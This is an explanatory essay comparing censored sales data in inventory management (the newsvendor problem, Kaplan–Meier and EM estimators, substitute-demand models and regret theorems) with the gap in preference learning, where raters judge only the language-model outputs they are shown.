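# Censored feedback in preference learning: what reward models miss when raters judge only the outputs they are shown

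## What sales records and preference data leave out

Preference learning trains language models on people's judgments of the models' outputs, but raters judge only the outputs they are shown. Sales records have a similar gap. A shop that stocks 15 units of a product and sells all 15 cannot tell from its sales records whether customers wanted 15 units or 40. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much to stock, have worked on this gap for decades and have developed estimators and theorems for it. Whether this work helps with preference learning depends on how closely the two gaps resemble each other.

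### The newsvendor problem

Write D for demand on a given day, meaning the number of units customers would buy if the shelf never ran out, and x for the stock. The till records sales,

S = min(D, x),

which is the smaller of the two numbers. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, give the case of a stock of 15 and a demand of 20. Sales come to 15, and the shop knows only that demand was at least 15. Statisticians call this censoring: the record holds a limit on a value in place of the value itself. On a day when the shop sells 11 of its 15 units, sales equal demand and the shop has learned D exactly.

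The gap matters because the shop has to choose x before it knows D. This is the newsvendor problem, after the seller who buys newspapers in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones at night. If each unit too many costs h and each unit too few costs b, the day's cost is

h · max(x − D, 0) + b · max(D − x, 0).

A seller with x papers is considering buying one more. The extra paper saves b if demand D exceeds x and costs h if it does not. Buying it pays if b · P(D > x) > h · P(D ≤ x), or equivalently if P(D ≤ x) < b / (b + h). The best stock is therefore the smallest quantity at which the chance of covering all demand reaches b / (b + h), which is called the critical fractile. A paper that costs 1 and sells for 4 has b = 3 and h = 1, so its critical fractile is 0.75 and the seller should stock enough to cover demand on three days out of four.

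Censoring causes harm when the best stock may be larger than any the seller has tried. Suppose the seller has always bought 15 papers and has sold out on 40 percent of days. Demand is below 15 on the other 60 percent, so the right stock is 15 or more. If customers want exactly 15 papers on every sold-out day, the seller should keep buying 15, but if they want 40, the seller should buy 40. The sales records would be the same in both cases, no matter how many years they covered. Staying at 15 when demand jumps to 40 costs 15 a day more than the best stock would, and buying 40 when demand never passes 15 costs an extra 25 a day. Economists and computer scientists call this excess regret, the loss compared with the best decision made with full knowledge.

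Besbes and Muharremoglu make the same point about the stock of 15, where even unlimited sales data would not show whether to order more. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) state it more generally. If past stocks all stayed below some level, two demand distributions that differ only above that level look identical in the data. In *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, Hssaine and Sinclair (2024) mention the extreme case of a shop that has always stocked nothing and so has never observed any demand.

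It can help to add a lost-sales indicator to the record, which shows whether the shop turned anyone away but not how many. It distinguishes a demand of exactly 15 from a demand of more than 15, but not 16 from 40. Besbes and Muharremoglu list several ways to get one. A shop can put up signs prompting customers to ask staff about a missing item, have staff note when someone accepts a substitute, or, if it sells online, look at the clicks on a product after it has run out.

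*Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (Van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) fits a stocking rule to censored sales and other facts known before ordering, in one estimation step that scales to hundreds of thousands of records.

### From a rater's choice to a trained policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, the text it responds to. A model viewed this way is called a policy. To collect preference data, developers sample two outputs from a policy for the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI used 33,000 prompts with compared outputs, and another 31,000 prompts for the final stage of training, to build InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited.

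Developers often keep less detail about a preference than the rater gave. Some forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, with no tie, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to "A" or "B" before training on them.

To get from choices to scores, developers assume that every output has a reward r, a number that nobody observes, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the difference:

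P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 raises that to 88 percent.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an output into a single score. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. It does this by minimising a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

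The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every output for a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so the scores have no natural zero. A rater who picks the less bad of two wrong answers can therefore leave the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

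In the last stage, developers train the policy to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. They do not let it move freely. A KL penalty charges the policy for departing from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and a constant β sets its weight. Lambert derives the policy that gives the best trade-off between score and penalty. For a fixed prompt and any output y,

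π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where π₀ is the reference policy, r(y) is the reward model's score and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

This formula covers every output, whether or not a rater ever saw one like it. The score for an unshown output is a prediction based on the outputs that raters did judge. Filling in a missing value with a model's prediction is called imputation, so ordinary preference learning already imputes on a very large scale. The exponential also magnifies errors in these predictions. With β at 0.1, a score that is too high by 0.5 multiplies the output's odds against a correctly scored rival by e^5, or about 148. The output may still be rare if the reference policy hardly ever writes it, but if the reference policy writes it now and then, it can come to dominate what the trained policy writes.

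The formula does not specify which outputs the raters see. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses separate symbols for the policy that generated the compared outputs and the reference policy in the KL penalty, since the two can differ. Lambert reports that practitioners widely believe on-policy data work best, meaning judgments of outputs from the model being trained or from closely related models. Many popular public datasets instead pool outputs from a range of models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them, so outsiders usually cannot find out how the outputs shown to raters were chosen.

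Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the raters' choices, but it needs the same pairs of outputs. Some developers use another language model as the rater, which is cheaper, but that model also judges only the outputs it receives. The gap is smaller in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, where a program can grade whatever the policy writes during training. It is widest for qualities like tone and helpfulness, for which no such program exists.

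### How far the two match

The comparison between the shop and the rater runs roughly as follows.

| In the shop | In preference learning |
|---|---|
| Stock level | Set of outputs shown to the rater |
| Recorded sales | Recorded choice among the shown outputs |
| Customer turned away | Better output that nobody showed |
| Lost-sales indicator | Option to reject every output shown |
| Over-ordering to see more of demand | Exploration: showing an output partly to learn how raters judge it |

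This pairing is an argument by analogy, and some rows are stronger than others. The last row seems fairly solid, because in both settings somebody accepts a probable loss now, in unsold papers or in a rater's time spent on a poor answer, to make better decisions later.

The analogy in the first row is weaker, because stock levels are ordered and outputs are not. A shop that stocks 20 units learns everything it would have learned by stocking 15, since min(D, 15) can be calculated from min(D, 20), where D is demand. Besbes and Muharremoglu use the fact that trying one stock level gives information about others. A rater's verdict on two poems gives information about a third only to the extent that the reward model treats the three as similar, and the model has to learn that similarity.

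The analogy between sales records and preference data is weakest for the customer who is turned away. She came to the shop, wanted something and left without it, so a member of staff could have counted her. When a better answer is never generated, nothing happens that anyone could count. The rater picks one of the two answers shown and moves on to the next prompt, perhaps without suspecting that a better one was possible.

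A button for rejecting every output shown would supply part of the missing information, as the lost-sales indicator does for the shop. Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, has offered a tie button, but that doesn't provide it because a tie between two bad answers looks the same as a tie between two good ones. The thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply comes closer because it records that the user wanted something else, though not what they wanted.

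### Censoring, truncation and selective observation

Statisticians distinguish several ways data can be incomplete, and the available corrections depend on which one applies. Under censoring, the record gives a limit on the missing value, as on the day with 15 sales from a stock of 15. Under truncation, the case leaves no record. For example, a driver whose car insurance has a deductible of 500 has no reason to file a claim for a scrape that costs 300 to repair, so the insurer doesn't know about the scrape or even how many like it occur.

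Selective observation is a different problem, in which the analyst can list the cases but has outcomes for only some of them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes an example from a consulting job with a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment data for the applicants its loan officers approved, but nobody could know whether those they refused would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave this problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant fails to return if the judge releases them.

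The term "censored" is not used consistently. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), for instance, describes bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk scores are meant to predict. The narrower sense is more useful here because the methods for censored demand depend on the limit. Demand on a sold-out day must have been at least 15, but an applicant who was refused a loan might have either repaid it or defaulted.

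Preference data can contain all of these gaps. If a user closes the chat without rating a reply, that reply is absent from a file of rated replies, which is truncation. If an answer deserves more than the maximum score of 5, the rater can still only give it a 5, which is censoring. Unshown outputs mostly fall under selective observation, because only their judgments are missing. Anyone with access to the policy can generate more outputs, list them and compute how probable each one was.

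Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, formalize this in terms borrowed from medical trials. The prompt and the two outputs are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. In principle, each rater has a choice for every possible pair of outputs, but the data include only the choice for the pair the rater saw. Inferring the other choices requires assumptions about coverage (how far the shown outputs include those a good policy would produce) and about which features of a text affect its reward.

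Who judges the outputs can also skew preference data. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like the jargon. The ratings of jargon then come mostly from people who favour it, and a reward model trained on them may overrate jargon for everyone else.

D'Amour's loan example illustrates how much selective observation can hide. A system stricter than the loan officers was easy to evaluate because every applicant it would have approved already had a loan and a repayment history, but a more lenient system was hard to evaluate because it would also have approved applicants the officers had rejected. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour discusses, put bounds on the unknown part by assuming first that all the unobserved borrowers repay and then that they all default. If a new system would approve 100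 applicants, and the officers had approved 80 of them, of whom 8 defaulted, then the default rate under the new system is between 8 and 28 percent.

The same bounds are nearly useless for a language model. A newly trained policy rarely repeats an output that raters were shown word for word, at least when its answers are long, so nearly everything it writes is unobserved, like the 20 unobserved applicants. Any narrower estimate requires assuming that new texts resemble old ones in the ways raters care about. The recorded choices alone do not establish this, though the assumption may often be reasonable.

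Unshown outputs look censored in one sense, because the best possible answer to a prompt is at least as good as the best answer shown, just as demand is at least as large as sales. But this limit holds for every prompt, whatever the rater chose, so it adds no information. A sell-out is informative in sales records because on other days stock is left over and sales equal demand. The usual tools for censored sales, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator and the EM algorithm, combine sell-out days with days that have leftover stock. An ordinary file of pairwise choices has no equivalent of leftover stock, because no entry indicates that the rater has seen the best possible answer.

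The analogy with demand needs testing, and no paper seems yet to have applied a censored-demand estimator to preference data. The errors may also differ. Sales never exceed demand, so a shop that treats sales as demand can only underestimate it, whereas a reward model can score an unshown output too high or too low. Training then shifts the policy towards the outputs that the model scores too high. It remains to be established which biases follow when raters judge only the outputs they are shown, and whether the shop's two remedies, stocking more and estimating the demand it missed, can correct them.

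## Methods for estimating demand from censored sales

A firm that could count the customers it turns away would not need to estimate missed demand. *Unconstraining Methods in Revenue Management Systems* (Guo, Xiao and Li, 2012) reviews more than 130 works on airline and hotel demand and explains why such counts are seldom good enough. The same customer may ask several times, booking agents may record the wrong reason for a lost sale, and only a small share of requests may come through a channel the firm controls. Most firms therefore estimate demand from their sales data.

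Estimating demand from censored sales requires knowing when the product ran out, which can be hard to recover later. Guo and colleagues give the example of a fare class with a limit of 85 bookings. It fills up and closes 17 days before departure, but cancellations bring it down to 79 by the day of the flight. A file of final bookings shows 79 sales and six free places, as if the class had never closed. Without the limit, it would have ended with 102 bookings.

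### Treating sales as demand, and dropping sold-out days

Suppose a shop stocked 10 units on each of five days and sold 6, 8, 10\*, 10\* and 10\*, where a star marks a sell-out. On each of another five days it stocked 20 and sold 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20\*.

The simplest method treats these sales as demand. According to Kumar and Mouchtaki, this is common in retail forecasting, where systems often rely on sales totals with no record of sell-outs. Average sales are 10.7, and sales exceed 12 on two days out of ten. The starred figures may be too low but cannot be too high, so the average is biased downward. At a critical fractile of 0.7, the shop would order 10, the smallest quantity that covers sales on seven of the ten days.

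This bias can grow over time. A stall that sells cherries by the kilo might face demand of 5 kilos on half of all days and 15 on the other half. The owner starts with 10 kilos a day and sells either 5 or 10, an average of 7.5. If she then stocks 7.5 kilos, her average sales fall to 6.25, and if she keeps stocking her latest average, her stock ends up close to 5, although average demand is still 10. Researchers call this a spiral-down. *RMM* (2022), which describes a software package for estimating customer choice, notes that leaving out unseen customers lowers the estimated variance of demand as well as its mean. A shop that holds extra stock for busy days will then hold too little of it. Ordering by the critical fractile doesn't solve the problem, because no quantile of past sales can be larger than the largest past stock.

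Another simple method is to drop the sold-out days. This leaves sales of 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15, with an average of 9.5, which is even lower than before. Busier days are more likely to be dropped. A day with a demand of 8 stays whether the shop stocked 10 or 20, a day with a demand of 12 stays only if the shop stocked 20, and a day with a demand of 25 never stays. Treating sales as demand at least counts a sold-out day as 10 or 20, and Guo and colleagues report a comparison of six methods by Zeni and Lawrence in which this did better than dropping the sold-out days. In this example, however, dropping them gives a higher order, 12 instead of 10 at a critical fractile of 0.7, because it removes the three 10s from the middle of the list.

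Dropping sell-out days does little harm if the sell-outs are unrelated to demand, for instance when late deliveries leave the shelf empty on random days. It can also bias the estimate upwards, as when a manager stocks so heavily for holidays that the shop sells out only on ordinary days. If it does so often, the remaining days will include too many holidays.

A shop could also replace the sales figure for each sold-out day with the average of the other days. In this example, it would enter 9.5 for three days on which it sold 10. Better methods use the fact that demand on those days was at least 10.

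### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator comes from medical statistics, where patients may leave a study before researchers learn how long they survive. *Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Huh, Levi and colleagues, 2011) applies it to inventory control. The paper proves that orders based on the estimator converge to the best ones when demand comes in whole units and the shop keeps adjusting its stock.

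The estimator builds the distribution of demand one level at a time. At each level, it takes the days when demand reached that level and stock exceeded it, and finds the share on which demand stopped there. A sold-out day counts only at levels below its stock.

The shop sorts its n days from lowest to highest sales and starts with a probability of 1. For the day in position i, it multiplies the probability by (n − i) / (n − i + 1) if stock was left over, and leaves it unchanged if the shop sold out. If two days have equal sales and the shop sold out on only one of them, the day with leftover stock goes first. The ten days, in order, are 6, 7, 8, 9, 10\*, 10\*, 10\*, 12, 15 and 20\*.

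| Demand level | Days still in the calculation | Share going beyond this level | Estimated chance that demand exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.2 |

The estimated chance that demand exceeds 9 is 0.6. The three days that sold out at 10 don't show whether demand reached 12, so the calculation for 12 excludes them. Demand exceeded 12 on two of the three remaining days, so the estimated chance that it exceeds 12 is two thirds of 0.6, or 0.4. Without this correction, raw sales give an estimate of 0.2.

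The same result follows from giving each day a weight of 0.1. The three days that sold out at 10 have a combined weight of 0.3, which the estimator shares equally among the three days with higher sales, giving each of them a weight of 0.2. This assumes that demand on the sold-out days, which must have been above 10, was spread in the same way as on the three days with higher sales.

The estimated chance that demand is 12 or less is 0.6, and the chance that it is 15 or less is 0.8. At a critical fractile of 0.7, the shop should therefore order 15 units, rather than the 10 it would order based on raw sales. At a critical fractile of 0.9, the order can't be determined from the data. The last 0.2 of the weight comes from the day that sold out at 20, and can't be moved to a day with higher sales because there isn't one. The shop should order at least 20, but the right number could be 21 or 60.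 Kumar and Mouchtaki assign the leftover weight to the highest demand considered possible, so the order depends on the choice of that maximum.

Three days also provide little data on demand above 10. Sales data from more days with a stock of 20 would reduce this problem, but more days with a stock of 10 would not.

The method assumes that stock levels are unrelated to demand, or at least that hidden demand behaves like visible demand at each level. Shops often break this assumption. If this shop stocks 20 on Saturdays because Saturdays are busy, the estimator uses Saturday demand to fill in the quiet weekdays, and the figure of 0.4 is too high. The shop can make separate estimates for Saturdays and weekdays if it has recorded why it stocked more, but managers who stock more on a hunch usually don't record the reason.

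Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, calculate how much difference an unrecorded forecast can make. In their example, daily demand is either 0 or 1. The log records a demand of 0 on 20 percent of days and a demand of 1 on another 20 percent. On the remaining 60 percent, the shelf was empty and demand is unknown. The Kaplan–Meier method divides these hidden days evenly, like the visible ones, and gives an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of no demand. They then let the odds on the hidden days differ from the visible odds by a factor of up to 11. The share of hidden days with no demand could then be anything from 1/12 to 11/12, so the overall chance of no demand lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Given the example's costs, the shop should order a unit if that chance is below 0.5 and nothing if it is above, but more days of the same log would not show which is the case.

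### Filling in sold-out days from an assumed distribution

To get past the largest stock, a shop can assume that demand follows a distribution with a known shape, such as the normal distribution, and estimate only its mean and standard deviation. A common way to do this is expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Fit the distribution to the recorded sales.
2. Replace the sales on each sold-out day with E[D | D > x], the average demand on days when demand D exceeds the stock x.
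3. Fit the distribution again to the completed data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value to fill in is

E[D | D > x] = μ + σ · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (x − μ) / σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a. If the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 4 and the shop sells out of 12 units, then a is (12 − 10)/4 = 0.5. The height of the curve there is 0.352 and the area to the right is 0.309. Their ratio is 1.14, so the filled-in value is 10 + 4 × 1.14, or about 14.6.

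A full version of EM also accounts for how demand varies around 14.6 across sold-out days. If the shop enters 14.6 for every sold-out day and calculates the standard deviation as usual, the estimate will be too small, and the shop will order too little at high critical fractiles.

EM is one way to find the mean and standard deviation that make the records most probable. Each day with leftover stock contributes the probability density at its exact demand, and each sold-out day contributes the probability that demand exceeds the stock. Economists call the model a Tobit model when the mean depends on recorded facts such as price or the day of the week.

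For the ten days of records, EM starts from the raw mean of 10.7 and a standard deviation of 3.9. The first pass replaces each 10\* with 13.4 and the 20\* with 21.3. After repeated passes, these replacements settle at 15.2 and 22.4, the mean at 12.5, and the standard deviation at 5.2. At a critical fractile of 0.7, the order is 15.3, almost the same as the Kaplan–Meier order. EM also gives an order of 19.2 at 0.9, where Kaplan–Meier gave none.

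That order quantity depends on the assumed shape of the demand distribution. The table below compares it with the quantity from fitting a lognormal distribution to the same ten days of sales. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of demand is normally distributed.

| Critical fractile | Order with normal demand | Order with lognormal demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.9 | 19.2 | 21.2 |
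| 0.99 | 24.7 | 34.3 |

The two shapes nearly agree at 0.7, where the shop has some data, and differ by almost 10 units at 0.99, where it has none. Ten days are too few to show which shape is right. A longer record could rule out one of them for demand below 20, but it would not test either shape above 20 unless the shop stocked more.

The filled-in value of 14.6 also depends on the assumption that demand follows a bell curve. As with the newspaper seller who always bought 15 papers, sales on sold-out days do not show how far demand exceeded the stock, so sales alone give no reason to choose 14.6 over 13 or 25.

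Airlines have used several versions of this method. Projection detruncation, developed at Boeing, fills in the median demand above the limit (14.1 in the example with a stock of 12) instead of the average. *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems* (Weatherford and Pölt, 2002) compared six methods on simulated bookings and found EM and projection detruncation the most robust. When limits affected 60 to 80 percent of the data, these two methods estimated average demand to be 20 to 80 percent higher than the simple methods did, and their forecasts were more accurate. Guo and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind assume a known distribution or booking curve, but firms often don't know the shape in advance.

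Analysts can also use the time of a sell-out to estimate the demand that came after it. The booking-profile method assumes that bookings follow the same curve on busy and quiet flights. If open flights usually have 70 percent of their final bookings 25 days before departure, and a class closes on that day with 84 bookings, the method estimates a final demand of 84 / 0.7, or 120. The pickup method instead adds the average number of later bookings to the 84. Both methods can give estimates above any limit the airline has set, but they are inaccurate if busy flights fill earlier than quiet ones.

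Machine-learning systems can apply a similar idea hour by hour. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales with sell-outs marked, comes with a method that keeps recorded sales for hours when the product was in stock and uses a model's estimates for hours when it was not. The model bases its estimates on discounts, weather and the calendar, without assuming a bell curve. It does assume that demand in sold-out hours resembles demand in in-stock hours with the same discounts, weather and dates. A local festival that empties the shelves by noon would break that assumption, because the inputs wouldn't show that the afternoon was unusual.

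### Substitutes and first-choice demand

All these methods treat each product separately. But when a product sells out, some of its customers buy a substitute, so the substitute's sales overstate how many people preferred it. Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2012), in *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data*, correct for both these extra sales and the sold-out product's lost sales. They estimate first-choice demand, which is what customers would have bought if every product had been available.

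Their method uses the multinomial logit model, which gives each product a weight v that measures how attractive it is, and gives buying nothing a weight too. The chance that a customer picks a product is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options, including buying nothing.

Suppose products A and B each have a weight of 1, buying nothing has a weight of 2, and 100 customers arrive each period. When both products are in stock, 25 customers buy A, 25 buy B and 50 leave without buying. If A sells out before the period begins, the total weight falls from 4 to 3, so B's sales rise to 33.3 and 66.7 customers leave without buying.

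A customer picks B with probability 1/4 when both products are available and 1/3 when A is missing. So B was the first choice of three quarters of the customers who bought it in the second period, and the other quarter, 8.3 customers, would have bought A. Similarly, 50 of the 66.7 who left would have left even if A had been available, and the other 16.7 wanted A. Adding 8.3 and 16.7 gives A's first-choice demand of 25.

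The seller doesn't know the weights, so the method estimates them by EM. Its inputs are the sales of each product, the periods when each was available, and the seller's share of all customers when everything is in stock, which is 50 percent here. It first sets the weights in proportion to total sales, which makes A look much less popular than B. It uses these weights to divide up the sales as above, adds the results to get first-choice demand for each product, uses those totals as new weights, and then repeats. The estimate of A's demand in the period without A goes from 12.1 to 18.4 to 21.7 and settles at 25.

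Simpler corrections can count the same customer twice. One airline rule divides a fare class's bookings by the fraction of time it was open, so 20 bookings in 10 days out of 30 give an estimated demand of 60 for the month. For products A and B, the rule correctly restores A's 25 customers in the period when A was missing. But it leaves B's sales at 33.3, which includes the 8.3 customers who switched from A, so those customers are counted under both products.

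Vulcano and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with five products over 15 periods. The least popular product was always available and sold 26 units, but on average only about 11 customers would have chosen it first. EM estimated 11.4. The most popular product was available for just four periods and sold 50 units. Its average first-choice demand was about 224, and EM estimated 207.5. Across the five products, the root-mean-square error was 9.4 units for EM and 26.9 for a method that filled in the periods when a product was unavailable with its average sales from the periods when it was available. The test favored EM, because EM was given the true market share and the simulated customers followed the choice rule it assumes.

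Real customers may not follow the multinomial logit rule, which says that the ratio between the chances of choosing two available options stays the same whatever else is on offer. If customers choose B and buying nothing in the ratio 1 to 2 when A is in stock, the rule implies that A's customers will split between them in the same ratio when A sells out. But if A and B are nearly identical brands of milk, most of A's customers will probably take B. If they are a flight at 7 a.m. and a flight at 7 p.m., many will refuse the other flight. Estimates therefore depend on which products the analyst groups together, as Vulcano and colleagues found with airline data.

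The procedure can also settle on a solution that is not the best one. On some datasets it pushed the estimated number of customers towards infinity or a product's weight towards zero, so Vulcano and colleagues recommend limiting the estimates to plausible values. Inaccurate stock records also cause errors. If the computer shows a product in stock when the shelf is empty, the method counts the lack of sales as a lack of interest. Vulcano and colleagues cite a study that found 65 percent of 370,000 inventory records at a large American retailer were inaccurate.

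The method also assumes that each product was either available or unavailable for the whole period. Vulcano and colleagues suggest splitting up periods where this is false, and *Demand Estimation from Sales Transaction Data* (2020) develops an algorithm for doing so with airline bookings. The problem is harder for a vending machine whose owner counts the stock only when refilling it. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes a machine that starts with 2, 3 and 2 units of three products and serves eight customers. If it sells 2, 1 and 2 units, there are 1,680 possible sequences of purchases and non-purchases. They are not equally likely, because an early sell-out changes what later customers can choose. Earlier EM methods could be computed exactly only for two or three sell-outs in a period.

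Wang and colleagues avoid listing the sequences by imagining a clock for each product that ticks at random, at a rate equal to the product's weight, and another clock for buying nothing. A product's ticks stop counting once its stock is gone. The order of the counted ticks then has the same probabilities as the order of customers' choices. Because the clocks run independently, multiplying their separate probabilities gives the probability of the recorded sales over any given running time. The method then only has to average over the running time. It gives exact results for 2,000 products and 2,000 periods in under ten minutes, but works only for the multinomial logit rule.

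### Customers who buy nothing

Sales records omit customers who look at the shelf and leave without buying. Vulcano and colleagues call this the fundamental incompleteness in the data, and because of it, quite different markets can produce the same sales.

Two versions of the example with A and B fit the sales records equally well. In the first, buying nothing has twice the weight of either product, and 100 customers come in each period. In the second, all three options have equal weight, and 75 customers come in the first period and 66.7 in the second. With both products available, a third of the 75 customers buy A and a third buy B, so each product sells 25. With A missing, half of the 66.7 customers buy B, so B sells 33.3. But in the second version, A's first-choice demand in the period without it is 22.2 instead of 25, with 11.1 customers switching to B and 11.1 leaving.

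Outside information can show which version is right. The first is correct if half of all potential customers buy from the seller when everything is in stock, and the second is correct if two thirds do. This share is hard to get. It depends on whether "buying nothing" covers only purchases from competitors or also people who buy from nobody, and a seller whose products often run out may rarely observe it. When Vulcano and colleagues tested assumed shares that were wrong by 10 or 20 percent, the weights changed considerably, but the estimates of first-choice demand changed much less.

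Some methods replace the market share with an assumption about how many customers arrive. If the same number arrive in every period, only the first version is possible, because the second requires 75 customers in one period and 66.7 in the other. Wang and colleagues prove that sell-outs at unknown times are enough to separate a constant arrival rate from customers' preferences. Subramanian and Harsha, in *Demand Modeling in the Presence of Unobserved Lost Sales*, let arrivals vary with recorded conditions such as holidays. Their program searches a range of possible values for the share of customers lost in each period and selects the combination that best fits both sales and arrivals. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026) uses purchase records to correct an existing, biased prediction of how many people leave without buying.

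Preference learning has the same problem. If a rater has to pick A or B and cannot reject both, the weight for buying nothing drops out of the formula, and the chance of picking A is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model if each reward is the logarithm of a weight. Its scores have no natural zero because there is no weight for buying nothing to measure them against. A retailer may be able to fill this gap by buying market-share figures, but developers would need to let raters reject every output.

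Choice-model EM is also limited because it estimates demand for a missing product from sales at times when that product was available. Vulcano and colleagues leave out any product that never sold, since they have no sales from which to estimate its weight. They also describe a version that calculates weights from features such as brand, size and price. That version could assign a weight to a product nobody has ever stocked, provided its features matter to customers in the same way as they do for other products. A reward model makes the same kind of assumption when it scores a new text.

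### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs to know | Can it estimate demand beyond the largest stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales as demand | Sales | No |
| Dropping sold-out days | Sales and which days sold out | No |
| Kaplan–Meier | Sales and which days sold out, with stock levels unrelated to demand | Only the total chance that demand is higher, not how much higher |
| EM or Tobit with one product | Sales, sold-out days, stock levels and the shape of the distribution | Yes, but the assumed shape determines the answer |
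| Booking profile or pickup | When bookings came in, when sales closed and how bookings usually build up | Yes, if busy and quiet periods follow the assumed pattern |
| Model for sold-out hours | Hourly sales and sell-outs, with facts such as prices and weather | Yes, if sold-out hours resemble similar hours in stock |
| Choice-model EM | Sales and availability of all the substitutes, plus market share or an assumption about arrivals | Yes, if customers switch between products as the choice rule predicts |

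## Theorems on censored sales: what can be learned and when to order more

Every estimate of demand above a shop's largest past stock depends on an assumption that the shop cannot check against its sales data. The shop doesn't always need such an estimate, because the best order may be smaller than stocks it has already tried. If it does, it can hedge, or order more and see how much it sells. Researchers have worked out what each choice costs.

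### When past sales are enough

In *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, Hssaine and Sinclair use the term "observable boundary" for the largest quantity a shop has ever stocked. They prove that if the chance of demand falling below this boundary is at least the critical fractile, a shop with enough data can bring its regret as close to zero as it likes. The best order then lies below the boundary. If the chance is smaller, some regret remains however much data the shop collects, unless the shop already knows that it will never need to order more than the boundary.

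The newspaper seller, who has always bought 15 papers and has a critical fractile of 0.75, can check this condition by counting sell-outs. If the seller sold out on 20 percent of days, demand was below 15 on the other 80 percent, so fewer than 15 papers will cover demand on three days out of four, however many papers customers wanted on the sold-out days. The condition fails once sell-outs pass 25 percent of days. For a product with a critical fractile of 0.98, it fails once they pass 2 percent, so the test is strictest for the products that a shop most needs to keep in stock.

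Now return to the case where the seller sold out on 40 percent of days, and the records fit both a low demand of 15 papers on those days and a high demand of 40. For an order q between 15 and 40, the extra daily cost compared with the best order is

q − 15 if demand is low, and 0.6 · (40 − q) if demand is high.

Leaving out a newspaper saves 1 on 60 percent of days and loses 3 on the other 40 percent, an average loss of 0.6 a day. With an order of about 24.4, the seller loses about 9.4 a day in either case. If 40 is the most the seller could ever need to order, no ordering rule can guarantee a smaller loss, even with unlimited data. Hssaine and Sinclair also prove that these two cases are the worst, so no other pattern of demand above 15 would make the hedged order cost more.

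In general, let λ be the boundary, p the share of days with demand below it, ρ the critical fractile and M the largest order that could be best. The hedged order is

λ + (M − λ) · (ρ − p) / (1 − p),

and the unavoidable loss is the cost of a surplus unit times the distance between this order and λ. Both numbers depend on M, which the seller has to get from somewhere other than the sales data. If M is 100 instead of 40, the hedged order rises to about 47 and the loss to about 32 a day. Without any upper limit, the possible loss has no limit either.

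Since the seller doesn't know p, Hssaine and Sinclair's algorithm estimates it from the days with the largest stock. On those days, sales fall below the boundary exactly when demand does, so the estimate is unbiased. The algorithm allows a margin of error, which is about 0.10 for 100 such days at the confidence setting in their experiments. For the newspaper seller, it works as follows:

- If sales were below 15 on at least 85 percent of the days, it orders the quantity that covered sales on 75 percent of them.
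- If sales were below 15 on fewer than 65 percent of the days, it places the hedged order.
- Between these limits, it can't tell which case applies and orders 15.

As the number of days N grows, the algorithm's worst-case regret approaches the unavoidable loss at a rate of about 1/√N. Hssaine and Sinclair prove that no algorithm can do much better. In one of their simulations, the best order was 89 and the largest past stock was about 70. The Kaplan–Meier estimator's worst-case regret was three times the unavoidable loss, while their algorithm's was 4.5 percent above it.

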